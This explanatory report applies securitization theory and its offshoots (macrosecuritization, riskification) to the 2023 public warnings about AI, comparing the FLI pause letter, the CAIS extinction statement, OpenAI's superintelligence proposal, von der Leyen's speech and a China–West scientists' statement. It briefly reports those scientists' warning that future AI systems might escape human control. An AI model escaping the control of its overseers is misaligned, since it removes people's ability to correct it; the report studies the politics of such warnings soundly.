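# Was the 2023 alarm about AI a macrosecuritization, a riskification or a failed securitization?

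## Securitization theory and the AI warnings of 2023

Securitization theory, developed in the field of international relations, explains how a problem comes to be treated as a matter of security. Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and their colleagues developed it from the late 1980s and are known as the Copenhagen School, after the city where many of them worked. They hold that no issue is inherently a matter of security. It becomes one when someone presents it as a threat to survival and the people whose support counts accept both the claim and measures they would refuse in ordinary politics. They call this process "securitization".

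In 2023 scientists, the heads of leading AI companies and some governments said publicly that artificial intelligence (AI) could endanger humanity as a whole. Within months the UN Security Council and an international summit had discussed the subject, but no government imposed the moratorium on training larger systems that some of those raising the alarm had asked for. International relations scholars have at least three concepts that could describe this outcome: an incomplete macrosecuritization, a riskification and a failed securitization. All three grew out of the Copenhagen School's theory or arguments with it, and they are hard to understand without it.

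### Security as a speech act

When the Cold War ended, scholars of security disagreed about what their field should cover. The "narrowers", as Eroukhmanoff calls them in *Securitisation Theory* (2018), kept to the state and the military balance between the United States and the Soviet Union. The "wideners" wanted to include non-military dangers that fell on people more than on states. Wæver, in *Securitization and Desecuritization* (1995), thought the wideners had accepted too much of the old view, because they still assumed that security exists before anyone speaks of it and that more of it is always better. He argued that if scholars kept adding things to protect on those terms, security would end up covering all of politics.

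Wæver argued that calling something a security problem is a speech act, a term from the philosophy of language for an utterance that performs an action. Someone who says "I promise" makes a promise, and people place bets and name ships in the same way. In his account, a state representative who says "security" about a development moves it into a special category and claims a right to use whatever means are necessary to block it.

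Under Wæver's test, a serious problem qualifies for that treatment only if it could undercut the political order and so change the terms on which people decide everything else. A country that loses its independence no longer sets its own taxes or runs its own schools, so a threat to its independence has to come before taxes and schools. Wæver took this pattern from war, drawing on the Prussian theorist Carl von Clausewitz, who argued that each side is under pressure to commit all its forces because the loser must submit to the winner's will. Economic or environmental dangers can follow the same pattern once leaders treat them as tests of whether the state survives.

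The power to declare such a test is easy to abuse. Wæver observed that power holders can always try to securitize an issue to gain control over it. According to Eroukhmanoff, he prefers "desecuritization", the return of an issue to normal politics. Securitization also poses a danger between states, which Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025) illustrates with the security dilemma. When one state acts to protect itself, other states cannot tell whether it means to defend or to attack, so they take precautions of their own and everyone ends up less secure.

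### Five roles and one example

Buzan, Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out the full five-part scheme in their 1998 book *Security: A New Framework for Analysis*. Eroukhmanoff's example of France after the Paris attacks of 13 November 2015 contains all five parts.

The securitizing actor is whoever presents the issue as a threat to survival, in this case President François Hollande. The referent object is what the actor wants to protect, here France, which Hollande called "a country of liberty", and its people. The threat was the Islamic State group, which he called "an army of jihadists". The audience is the people whose acceptance the actor needs. In a democracy, according to Eroukhmanoff, this includes the public, to whom a government must sometimes justify suspending normal politics. Extraordinary measures are actions that people would not accept under the normal rules. Hollande announced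 immediate border controls and a state of emergency, which gave the security forces controversial powers inside France.

Speakers in speeches of this kind tend first to describe a threat to existence, then to warn that a point of no return is close, and finally to offer a way out. Eroukhmanoff finds this sequence in a speech by the British prime minister, David Cameron, to the House of Commons on 2 December 2015 in favour of military action in Syria. Cameron spoke of "a fundamental threat to our security", said that "we should not wait any longer", and told members that the only question was how best to fight terrorism.

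The theory fits AI less well, beginning with the referent object. Copenhagen scholars let this vary by field, so it can be an ecosystem or an endangered species in environmental politics, or a group's identity in social questions. But in 1995 Wæver wrote that the concept of security refers to the state, and he found no tradition or literature behind a phrase such as "global security". A warning on behalf of all humanity is therefore hard to fit into the early theory. Buzan and Wæver later added a larger scale, macrosecuritization, to cover such cases.

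It is also unclear who the securitizing actor was. Eroukhmanoff reserves that role for people with the power to lift an issue above politics. She classes academics, think tanks and the media as "functional actors", who influence how others see a threat but lack that power. *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* (Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, 2025) almost reverses these roles, treating scientists and technical experts as the securitizing actors and national governments and multilateral organizations as the functional actors whom the experts try to engage. By Eroukhmanoff's definition, an open letter from researchers cannot securitize anything until someone with political power takes it up, whereas by Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells's, the letter is already a securitizing move.

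### From a move to a securitized issue

A securitizing move is an attempt to present an issue as a threat to survival. Stritzel (2007) notes that Buzan and Wæver define securitization itself as a *successful* speech act. According to Eroukhmanoff, the audience must agree on the nature of the threat and support extraordinary measures for it to succeed. If the audience rejects the claim, a move has still been made, but the securitization has failed, however alarming the language.

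The evidence that a securitization has succeeded is often indirect. Eroukhmanoff counts the French case as a success because Hollande then increased air strikes in Syria and ordered the state of emergency. She infers the audience's acceptance from what the government was able to do. Scholars still disagree about which audience counts and how to tell when it has accepted a claim.

They also disagree about how exceptional the measures have to be. In *‘Securitization’ revisited*, Balzacq, Léonard and Ruzicka compare the Copenhagen definition, in which an issue leaves "normal politics", with one by Balzacq that doesn't depend on a distinction between normal and exceptional. Balzacq's definition requires that an audience come to see a threat as unprecedented, and that there be a "customised policy" against it. Nobody in that debate was writing about 2023, but the difference also matters for the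 AI warnings. A government that sets up a new institute to test AI models has done nothing outside the normal rules, so the institute is not a sign of securitization on the Copenhagen definition, though it might be on Balzacq's.

The Copenhagen School places issues on a scale with three positions. A non-political issue has not reached public debate. A politicized issue is on the public agenda; people worry about it, and governments weigh it against other goods, as they do with other business. An issue is securitized when the audience has accepted it as a threat to survival, so that urgency can justify measures that would otherwise look undemocratic. Issues can move in either direction, and movement back down the scale is called desecuritization.

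AI was already high on this scale before 2023. Guterres (2023), in *Secretary-General's remarks to the Security Council on Artificial Intelligence*, recalled telling the UN General Assembly six years earlier that the technology would have a dramatic effect on development, work and the social fabric. In the United States, some official bodies had gone further. A 2019 report by the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised the president and Congress, mentioned China 696 times, and Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells classify it as securitization based on a threat. This is national securitization, in which the state is the referent object and a rival state is usually the threat. In 2023 a different claim became prominent, that AI itself endangered everyone.

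Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells also illustrate where politicization ends. They argue that normal politics can produce a rule requiring developers of large models to report their training and test results, since drug makers and airlines already follow similar rules. Securitization would probably have to come first if a government or an intergovernmental agency were to register, monitor and control every AI system above some level of capability. By this standard, much AI policy can be made without presenting AI as a threat to survival.

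### What the classification leaves open

Scholars use securitization theory to classify how people treat a danger, which is a separate question from whether the danger is real. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells write that securitizing an issue does not imply that it truly endangers a state's survival, only that someone has persuasively portrayed it that way. Eroukhmanoff points out that people who call the Islamic State group securitized do not deny that the group exists or that it organized attacks in Europe.

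Still, the line is easy to cross. Eroukhmanoff also argues that European leaders magnified the threat, noting that groups such as the IRA killed more people in Western Europe in the 1970s and 1980s than Islamist terrorists have recently. She may be right, but her argument is about the size of the danger and rests on casualty figures. The five roles would fit the French case equally well if the attackers had killed ten times as many people.

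The same caution applies to AI. We cannot tell whether AI is safe or likely to cause extinction from whether the warnings of 2023 securitized it, because people sometimes ignore real dangers and sometimes mobilize against imaginary ones.

Existential risks are risks of human extinction or of a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects. Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, observe that many researchers who study these risks treat them as hard facts, however difficult to measure, and treat security as a good that people can in principle attain. Hobson and Corry ask instead what happens politically when someone speaks for "humanity" and claims emergency powers on its behalf. A reader can find their worry about such claims persuasive and still think the risk is large.

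### The events of 2023

Six events make up the core of the story.

- 22 March: In the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from an American nonprofit, signatories called for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, and for a government moratorium if the laboratories did not agree quickly.
- 24 May: Prime Minister Rishi Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and the UK Government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023) listed "existential threats" among the risks they discussed, Downing Street's first acknowledgement of such a risk according to a Guardian report that Hobson and Corry cite.
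- 30 May: The Center for AI Safety, another American nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that set the risk of extinction from AI beside pandemics and nuclear war, and Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*, counted more than 350 signatories.
- 18 July: The UN Security Council held its first formal meeting on AI, for which Security Council Report's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) listed Secretary-General António Guterres, Jack Clark of Anthropic and Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences as briefers.
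- 30 October: President Joe Biden signed an executive order that, as Cuéllar (2023) notes in *The UK AI Safety Summit Opened a New Chapter in AI Diplomacy*, required certain companies to tell the government about training runs and test results for advanced models that could threaten national security.
- 1–2 November: Britain hosted the first international AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, where, as Kinnard (2023) reported in *Sunak says agreements at UK summit tip the balance*, 28 nations including the United States and China signed a declaration on the risks of AI.

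Hollande had an enemy to point to, but some of the people raising the alarm about AI were also building it. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic all signed the May statement. Roose called it unusual for company heads to argue that their own products might pose grave risks while racing their competitors to develop them.

### Three readings and three obstacles

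The 2023 alarm can be read as an incomplete macrosecuritization, an attempt to securitize AI above the level of any single state, with humanity as the referent object. Governments accepted part of the claim, but the great powers did not agree to treat AI as a threat to human survival and did not adopt the measures demanded by those who issued the boldest warnings.

Olaf Corry uses the term "riskification" for governing the conditions that make harm possible, through precaution and long-term management, rather than defending against a direct threat, as in securitization. If the 2023 alarm is read as riskification, governments took the warnings seriously and gave the work of responding to regulators, testing institutes and expert panels.

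The 2023 alarm was a failed securitization if the warners made a securitizing move and the audiences whose support they needed did not accept it. In that case, AI remained a politicized issue, prominent and much debated but still subject to ordinary trade-offs against growth, jobs and national advantage.

Few scholars have classified these events directly. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells come closest, with a study of twenty-five texts from American government bodies, technical organizations and the press. They call the Center for AI Safety's sentence a macrosecuritization based on threat, and find that the language of risk predominates in Biden's order. *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (2026), a comparison of the United States, the European Union and China, treats stories of existential risk from AI as securitizing moves. It cautions that securitization theory is better at explaining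 why AI reached the security agenda than what different systems of government then do about it.

Buzan and Wæver published their work on macrosecuritization in 2009, and Corry introduced riskification in 2012 in an article on climate politics. Both of these broader theories predate the events of 2023, so anyone who uses either one to classify the whole year is applying it to events its originators were not discussing.

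The choice of reading matters because each implies a different obstacle to international action. If 2023 was an incomplete macrosecuritization, the obstacle is rivalry between great powers. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells cite the political scientist Nathan Sears, who attributes past failures to macrosecuritize global dangers mainly to states putting national power and security ahead of humanity's survival. A better-argued letter from scientists would do little to change that. If 2023 was a failed securitization, the obstacle is an unpersuaded audience, and a better-argued letter, stronger evidence or a more trusted messenger could change its mind.

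If 2023 was a riskification, officials already accept that there is a danger, and the obstacle for campaigners who want development to stop is the kind of response officials chose. Standards, tests and reporting rules manage a technology while companies go on developing it, so they offer these campaigners little. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells conclude that managing risks allows more sustainable and more cooperative long-term responses than identifying threats does. Anyone who agrees with them would see a turn to risk management in 2023 as progress.

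## What the main statements of 2023 said was threatened and what they asked for

Which reading fits 2023 depends partly on what the people raising the alarm claimed and what they wanted others to do. Five texts cover most of the range: the March letter, the May sentence, a proposal OpenAI published in May, a September speech by European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen, and an October joint statement by Chinese and Western scientists. None of the writers used the vocabulary of securitization. Apart from Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells's coding of the May sentence, sorting these texts into the Copenhagen School's roles is this report's own application of the theory.

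### Why a move needs both a threat and a measure

Securitization requires an audience to accept both a threat and the measures against it, so a speaker who presents only the threat asks for very little. A minister can agree that human extinction would be terrible and that somebody should prevent it, then do nothing. Because she was given no measure to reject, nobody can tell whether the warning persuaded her.

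Officials have a reason to stop weighing a drastic demand against its drawbacks only if it comes with a claim that survival is threatened. Without that claim, they will weigh it as they would a tax or a safety rule, which is ordinary politics.

### A demand in March and a warning in May

The Future of Life Institute's letter has the most precise demand of the five. Its signatories called for an immediate pause of at least six months that would be public and verifiable and include every key developer. If developers did not pause, governments should impose a moratorium. The signatories did not want to pause AI development in general. During the pause, developers and independent experts would write shared safety protocols, which outside experts would audit. The signatories also asked policymakers for other measures, including new regulators, tracking of large pools of computing power, liability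 for harm and public money for safety research.

The signatories pose the gravest dangers in the letter as questions. They begin with propaganda and the automation of jobs, go on to "nonhuman minds that might eventually outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us", and end with "Should we risk loss of control of our civilization?" Signing a question commits a person to less than signing an assertion, so someone worried only about propaganda and jobs could sign this list in good conscience.

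But the questions are rhetorical, since the signatories plainly expected the answer to be no. They also asserted directly that AI systems able to compete with humans "can pose profound risks to society and humanity", and that laboratories were in an "out-of-control race" to build machines that even their creators could not understand or reliably control. They never stated outright that human survival was at stake.

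OpenAI had written that "at some point" developers might need independent review before training new systems, and might need to limit how fast they increased the computing power used to train them. The signatories wrote that "that point is now."

The measure is less exceptional than the word "moratorium" suggests. A voluntary pause by companies breaks no political rule, and only the fallback, a government ban on training, comes close to breaking one. The signatories pointed out that society had paused dangerous technologies before, citing human cloning, heritable changes to human genes, eugenics and gain-of-function research, in which scientists give pathogens new abilities to study them. These precedents make a pause easier to accept, but they also make it look like something normal politics can deliver.

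The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, which appeared on 30 May, is by contrast stronger on the threat than on the demand. Its single sentence names "the risk of extinction from AI" and calls for making its reduction "a global priority", alongside other dangers to whole societies, with nuclear war and pandemics as examples. It proposes no measure, sets no deadline and addresses no one in particular. Even the priority it claims is modest by the standard of securitization theory. Wæver's test was whether a problem has to come before everything else, whereas the signatories put extinction "alongside" other risks, though pandemics and nuclear war are themselves unusually serious.

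The omission was deliberate. Dan Hendrycks, the centre's director, told the *New York Times* that a long menu of interventions "dilutes the message". John Mecklin quoted the remark in the *Columbia Journalism Review* (CJR, 2023) and added that the signatories did not necessarily agree on what the threat might look like or how to stop it. According to *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers* (Meyer, 2023), Hendrycks also worried that "people might object to small details" in a longer text.

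The centre set itself a limited aim in the preamble, to "open up discussion" and create "common knowledge" of how many experts took the most severe risks seriously. On the Copenhagen School's scale, getting an issue discussed is politicization. Hendrycks went further in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), calling for global action and for as much effort as the world had put into reducing the risk of nuclear war. That comparison suggests treaties and inspections, but he did not mention either.

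Together, the two texts would come close to a complete move, and Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026), in a critical review of research on existential risk from AI, treat them as parts of a single "narrative of catastrophic AI". But only some signatories put their names to both, among them Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook. Elon Musk and Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak signed the letter but, as Meyer noted, not the sentence. Altman signed the sentence but had criticized the letter for lacking "technical nuance about where we need the pause", so an official who believed his warning about extinction had no reason to think that he also wanted a six-month pause.

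### Two texts with a threat and a measure

OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), by Altman and his co-founders Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, came out on 22 May, between the letter and the sentence. By superintelligence they meant systems far more capable than even artificial general intelligence, which usually means AI that could match people at most kinds of work. They thought it conceivable that within ten years AI would surpass experts in most fields and produce as much as one of today's largest corporations. "Given the possibility of existential risk," they wrote, "we can't just be reactive."

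The founders wanted the leading developers to coordinate, either by joining a project set up by major governments or by agreeing to limit how much AI capability could grow each year. They also expected the world to need "something like an IAEA" (the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities). This authority would cover any effort above a threshold of capability or computing power and could inspect systems, require audits and restrict deployment. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells think such control would probably require securitization first, so the founders' document contained both a threat to survival and an extraordinary measure.

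The proposal does not describe an emergency. The founders wrote that "now is a good time to start thinking" about the subject and that an agency would "eventually" be necessary. Compancould adopt parts of the regime voluntarily first, and individual countries could follow. They judged the risks of existing systems to be about the same as those of other internet technologies, and they opposed licences and audits for anything below the threshold. They rejected stopping development altogether because it would take "something like a global surveillance regime" and might still fail. A week earlier, Altman had made a more immediate and ordinary request to Congress, reported by Quartz, for a new American agency to license large models.

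In October 2023, Bengio, Russell, and Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University in Beijing convened the first of the International Dialogues on AI Safety at Ditchley Park, near Oxford. FAR.AI, the nonprofit that organized it, said in *Leading Scientists Call for Global Action at International Dialogue on AI Safety* (2023) that the meeting was meant to prepare for cooperation to prevent the worst outcomes, including human extinction.

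Nineteen people signed the resulting statement, whose text is in the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023). They warned that AI might soon help terrorists develop weapons of mass destruction and that future systems might escape human control altogether. They concluded that "AI may pose an existential risk to humanity in the coming decades".

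They then asked for mandatory registration of every model above a capability threshold, including open-source copies, independent audits, and government monitoring of large data centres. They recommended "red lines" but did not say what these should be. If a system crossed one, its operators would have to shut it down immediately, along with every copy. They also wanted developers of the most advanced models to show regulators, during training and again before release, that their systems would not cross these lines, and to spend at least a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety.

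The Chinese version of the statement is stronger. The English text says AI "may" pose an existential risk, while the Chinese says it "will" (*jiang*). In English, developers "should" satisfy regulators about the red lines; in Chinese, they "must" (*bixu*) do so to win approval. The difference may be an accident of translation, but officials in Beijing and London, reading in their own languages, would have received slightly different warnings.

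### The May sentence in the European Parliament

A few politicians signed the May sentence, including the American congressman Ted Lieu, but most of the people behind these four texts held no public office. Eroukhmanoff's definition of a securitizing actor requires political power, and the strongest candidate under it is von der Leyen (2023). She read out the whole May sentence to the European Parliament on 13 September, in *2023 State of the Union Address by President von der Leyen*.

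She then set a deadline, saying that AI was moving faster than even its developers had expected and that there was a "narrowing window of opportunity" to guide it. So far this matches the sequence in Cameron's speech on Syria, but the way out von der Leyen offered was ordinary policy. She urged quick adoption of the AI Act, which the Commission had already proposed and which she described as "pro-innovation". She wanted minimum global standards and an expert body for AI like the IPCC, the panel that summarizes climate science for governments. She also announced that start-ups could use Europe's supercomputers to train their models, which would speed up AI development.

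The passage comes in the part of the speech on digital policy, right after the part on competitiveness. She did not mention AI in the later part on security. Bareis and colleagues cite the speech to argue that the catastrophic narrative is already shaping policy. The speech shows how quickly the wording spread, but it is weaker evidence about policy, because the AI Act predated the May sentence and everything else on her list would make sense even if AI posed no risk of extinction.

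### The five texts compared

| Text | Speaker's authority | Referent object | Threat | Urgency | Measure demanded | Addressee |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute, 22 March | AI researchers, technology executives, public figures | Society, humanity, "our civilization" | A race to build uncontrollable AI; replacement by nonhuman minds, as a question | Immediate | Pause of at least six months above GPT-4; audited safety protocols | All AI laboratories; governments if they fail to act |
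| OpenAI, 22 May | Founders of the company behind GPT-4 | Humanity, by implication | Superintelligence, with a possible existential risk | Conceivably within ten years | International inspectorate above a threshold; possible yearly limit on capability growth | Leading developers and major governments |
| Center for AI Safety, 30 May | AI scientists, company heads, public figures | Humanity, by implication | Extinction from AI | None stated | None beyond "a global priority" | None named |
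| von der Leyen, 13 September | President of the European Commission | Humanity and "our societies" | Extinction, in the words of the May sentence | A "narrowing window" | AI Act, expert panel, global standards, supercomputers for start-ups | European Parliament, EU governments, partner countries |
| Center for Human-Compatible AI, 31 October | Senior scientists from China and the West | Humanity | Misuse, loss of control, existential risk | Misuse soon; existential risk within decades | Registration, audits, red lines with shutdown, a third of research budgets for safety | Governments and AI developers |

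No row is complete, though the October statement comes closest to a full securitizing move. Even there, the danger to survival may be decades away.

### What signatories meant by signing

A list of signatories is not a reliable record of who believes a statement. Within days of publishing its letter, the Future of Life Institute (2023) acknowledged that not all signatories agreed with it "a hundred percent", and that someone had maliciously added false names before the official release.

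In *Why They're Worried*, Struckman and Kupiec (2023), students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) writing for a course, tried to find out what the genuine signatories thought. They sent 143 emails, to the first hundred signatories with public addresses and to nearly every early signatory from MIT. Thirty-seven people contributed, 21 in conversation and the rest in writing.

Almost none of them had signed in serious hope of a six-month pause. Alessandro Perilli, a former technology executive, doubted that anyone who signed had expected one. A large majority also did not foresee the apocalyptic outcomes in the letter. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line" and said that doomsday was "not upon us", but did not say whether it might come later.

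The respondents all believed that companies were moving too fast. Some wanted to give cautious developers an excuse to slow down, while others hoped to stir regulators or the public. Their worries included disinformation, job losses, emotional attachment to chatbots and the concentration of power in a few companies. A few accepted the existential argument, including James Koppel, a software researcher, who held that even a one per cent chance of AI wiping out humanity was reason enough not to pursue it.

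The sample is small and, as Struckman and Kupiec admit, biased. About three quarters of their emails brought no contribution, and one interviewee, the former Microsoft executive Yu-Ting Kuo, had not signed the letter. They give no figure for the "large majority", and neither of their questionnaires asked directly about extinction. MIT News repeated *Wired*'s summary that "relatively few" signatories worried about a looming threat to humanity. That seems true of the people who answered, but no one can infer from them that it was true of the 27,565 people who had signed by 5 May.

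Even so, the result fits the wording of the letter, which presented the existential dangers as questions. Many signatories seem to have treated those questions as open.

The May sentence left less room for this, because it contains hardly anything else to agree with. Yet the security expert Schneier wrote in *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI* that he had signed it and did not think AI posed a risk of human extinction. He had read it as ranking AI with pandemics and nuclear war as a risk "worth taking seriously, but not something to panic over", and the headlines about extinction surprised him. He is one of several hundred signatories, and most of the others may well have meant exactly what they signed.

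A signatory's private doubts do not cancel a securitizing move, just as a person who says "I promise" without meaning it has still promised. Officials had only the published words to react to. The doubts matter later, when somebody has to argue for the measures, because a signatory who never believed the claim has little reason to press for them.

Still, some of Struckman and Kupiec's respondents were open to harsh measures even though they did not firmly believe in the existential threat. Vardi, Phillip Isola of MIT and an anonymous respondent raised the possibility of regulating advanced AI as tightly as nuclear and biological weapons. Vardi thought the "clear and present danger" was reason enough to consider this.

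A similar gap between a public appeal and what its signatories wanted appeared in July 2026, when 1,224 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter. Zvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, called it a request to be able to pace AI development. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Fortune (2026) that many of the signatories did not want a pause.

### When the builders give the warning

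Other signatories besides the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic also built AI. Fortune (2023) listed Emad Mostaque of Stability AI and Connor Leahy of Conjecture among the early signatories of the March letter, which objects to leaving such decisions to "unelected tech leaders". Three DeepMind researchers were also among its prominent signatories. Musk later started his own AI company, xAI. According to Time, Hendrycks became its safety adviser.

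Some listeners gave the warning more weight because it came from people building the technology. In *Statement by President von der Leyen at Session III of the G20*, three days before her speech to Parliament, von der Leyen (2023) called it "telling" that even AI's makers were asking political leaders to regulate. People rarely call for limits on their own trade, and developers can know things about unreleased systems that outsiders do not. The Center for AI Safety appealed to this kind of authority when it put company heads at the top of its list of notable signatories and pointed to a scientist behind every version of GPT.

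Others became more suspicious. Goudarzi (2023), writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, observed that AI is not a natural disaster like a tsunami, and asked why anyone would keep releasing and improving a technology that caused such fears. Meyer suspected that the vagueness of the May sentence suited company heads because it advertised the power of their technology without limiting what they could do with it. The record supports Meyer only in part. Altman had called for concrete measures earlier the same month, namely licensing and an international inspectorate, but the inspectorate would not have covered OpenAI's existing products.

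OpenAI's founders had already answered Goudarzi's question. They expected superintelligence to make the world much better, and they thought trying to stop it would be risky and difficult because costs were falling and the number of developers was growing. If they were right about the difficulty, one company's withdrawal would change little. Benjamin Kuipers, a computer scientist at the University of Michigan, similarly told Struckman and Kupiec that a pause was unlikely, partly because companies did not trust one another to join it. A developer who believes this can sincerely ask for outside control while continuing to build.

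OpenAI's founders were unusual securitizing actors. Wæver had in mind speakers who want to block a development, but the founders wanted AI development to continue and asked for rules under which it could. Their position made them well informed about the danger but poorly placed to argue for stopping.

Company heads were also less likely to sign statements that made concrete, immediate demands. Altman and Hassabis did not sign the March letter, and neither they nor Amodei signed the October statement, which called for spending a third of research budgets on safety. But that statement came out of a small meeting that scientists had convened, so the company heads may never have been asked to sign it.

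## Macrosecuritization: when humanity is the thing to be protected

Most of the warnings in 2023 were about a danger to humanity, or to something close to it. Early Copenhagen scholars would have expected such warnings to persuade few people. Buzan and Wæver (2009) restated the reasons for this in *Macrosecuritisation and security constellations*, and then extended securitization theory to cover larger-scale claims.

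### Why states are easier to protect than humanity

Buzan and Wæver divide world politics into three levels: individuals at the bottom, collective political units in the middle, and the international system as a whole at the top. The collective units, usually states, treat each other as friends or enemies. The Copenhagen School had expected most securitization to happen at the middle level, because collective units can easily present one another as threats, while speakers at the other two levels have trouble finding an audience.

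A warning that all of humanity is in danger concerns everybody, but humanity has no parliament that could grant emergency powers and no outsiders to unite against. A government that warns of a neighbour's army can point to a visible enemy, and its citizens already think of themselves as a group that someone could conquer. A person whose own life is in danger has a different problem, because she can rarely persuade others to suspend the rules on her behalf.

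The law also makes macrosecuritization harder. As Vuori notes in *Chinese Macrosecuritization* (2024), legal systems typically provide for national emergencies, so a government that declares one gains powers. An international declaration of a climate emergency grants no such powers and mainly records that those who made it think the threat is serious.

Buzan and Wæver nonetheless suspected that their colleagues had missed groups between the middle level and the top, such as ideological blocs, religions and civilizations. These extend beyond single states without including everyone, and leaders have long asked people to make sacrifices for them.

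### What a macrosecuritization organizes

A macrosecuritization follows the same steps as any other securitization, but its referent object is larger than a state or region, and this larger claim can link many smaller securitizations.

The Cold War is Buzan and Wæver's main example. The struggle between the two camps overrode many local security concerns. In Asia it dominated regional rivalries so thoroughly that, according to Vuori, its effects on the region's security arrangements are still visible. A government fighting rebels at home could call them communists or agents of imperialism, which made the local conflict part of the worldwide one and attracted outside help.

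Buzan and Wæver call such a pattern a "security constellation", a set of securitizations that depend on one another across different levels, actors and fields such as the military, the economy and the environment. A scholar who studied only the local rebellion would have trouble explaining why a distant superpower paid for it. The overarching threat outranks all the others in some constellations, while in others it only groups them and each government keeps its own priorities.

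The larger claim doesn't always take hold locally. Vuori cites research on Indonesia, where Cold War anti-communism fitted an existing way of talking about "bad elements" who threatened the social order. After the fall of President Suharto, the American-led war on terror did not dominate Indonesian talk of security in the same way, although its supporters there also framed it in local terms.

Macrosecuritizations differ in their referent object, which may be a civilization, the system of states or the whole species. They also differ in their comprehensiveness, meaning how many fields of policy the claimed threat covers, and in how far the relevant audiences accept the claim.

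A case can be high on one dimension and low on another. Climate change endangers the whole planet and touches most fields of policy, yet Vuori thinks that for a long time governments "macropoliticized" it instead of macrosecuritizing it. Speakers described the threat in increasingly apocalyptic terms but mostly proposed measures within regular politics.

### A threat to everyone, or one side speaking for everyone

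Buzan and Wæver distinguish four kinds of universal claim, meaning claims to speak for the whole world. The examples here are Vuori's.

| Kind of claim | What its speakers hold | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusive | One set of beliefs would give all people the best life | Marxism, Christianity |
| Exclusive | One group has superior rights over the rest | Nazism, Japan's pan-Asian imperial doctrine |
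| Existing order | Something endangers the institutions on which international life rests | Threats to state sovereignty by transnational groups |
| Physical threat | Something endangers humanity or the planet itself | Nuclear war, climate change, pandemics |

Buzan and Wæver proposed four modern macrosecuritizations: the Cold War, the campaign against nuclear weapons, climate change and the war on terror. Only nuclear weapons and climate change physically threaten everybody. In the Cold War, each camp offered its own system to all of humanity and treated the other as the danger, so neither could be fully secure until the other gave way. Nuclear weapons, by contrast, endangered both the United States and the Soviet Union, and mutual disarmament could in principle have protected both.

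The war on terror is a harder case because it shows that an audience can accept a threat and grant measures that then fail. The United States presented terrorism as a threat to civilized states everywhere, which comes closest to the "existing order" claim. This was very successful as a securitization, and Vuori counts allies, competitors and even enemies of the United States among those who took part. But the wars that followed in Afghanistan and Iraq exposed the limits of American power, and the United States lost support even among its allies after revelations of torture and surveillance.

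It was also a war against particular people. An analyst can best judge whether humanity is really the referent object by asking whether protection requires some group of people to lose. If it does, the politics will resemble national securitization, even if the speaker sincerely believes that everyone will benefit in the end.

*Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, shows how easily appeals to protect humanity and appeals to national security blur together. It argues that the United States must stay ahead of China in building superintelligence, and presents this as a duty to the free world and to humanity. *Against Aschenbrenner*, a critical reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, counts 31 uses of "national security" in the essay and six of "humanity". Word counts are crude evidence, but the essay also names China as the adversary and winning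 as the remedy, which suggests the same emphasis on national security.

### Sears's theory of failure

Buzan and Wæver explained what macrosecuritizations are. Nathan Sears, a Canadian political scientist, asked why they fail when human survival is at stake. He defended his dissertation at the University of Toronto in October 2022 (Lecavalier and Stiles 2023) and died in March 2023, six days before the Future of Life Institute published its letter. AI since 2014 was one of his three main case studies, but he never classified the events of 2023.

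Sears defined "macrosecuritization failure" as a process in which someone with a reasonable claim to speak on an issue presents it as an existential threat to humanity and offers hope of survival through extraordinary action, but states then fail to do enough "to reduce or neutralize the danger".

That last condition departs from the Copenhagen School, for whom the audience's acceptance is enough for a securitization to succeed. Suppose every major government declared an emergency over a new virus and closed its borders, but the virus spread anyway. Copenhagen scholars would count this as a successful securitization, while Sears would count it as a failure. To apply his standard, the analyst must also judge how large the danger is and whether states have reduced it, which Copenhagen scholars deliberately avoid doing.

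Sears traced the failure of macrosecuritization to competition between two accounts of the same danger. In "humanity securitization" the species needs protection, and the remedies are cooperation, mutual restraint and limits on sovereignty. In national securitization the remedies are military strength and deterrence against a rival. The two compete because a government that sees a new weapon as a danger to everyone has a reason not to build it, while one that fears a rival will build it first has a reason to hurry.

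No world government exists to settle the contest, so Sears gave the decisive role to the great powers. Macrosecuritization can succeed if they agree that a danger threatens all of humanity and must take priority, but it fails if they mainly fear one another. The memorial essay *Nathan Sears* describes a 2021 paper in which he used an unusual test for great powers, whether a state had the material capacity to destroy humanity, and concluded that the United States, Russia and China met it.

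He named three variables that influence which account wins:

- The stability of the distribution of power among states. When one state is gaining quickly on another, or a new weapon might upset the balance, restraint looks more dangerous.
- The power and interests of domestic securitizing actors. Scientists, generals and officials compete to persuade the state, and they rarely have equal access to its leaders.
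- The beliefs of political leaders about threats. Two presidents with the same advisers and the same rival may still fear different things.

Great-power consensus explains less by itself than it may seem to, because if success means that the major states acted together against a danger, they had to agree almost by definition. Most of the explanation comes from the three variables, which an analyst can in principle observe before anyone knows how the negotiations will end.

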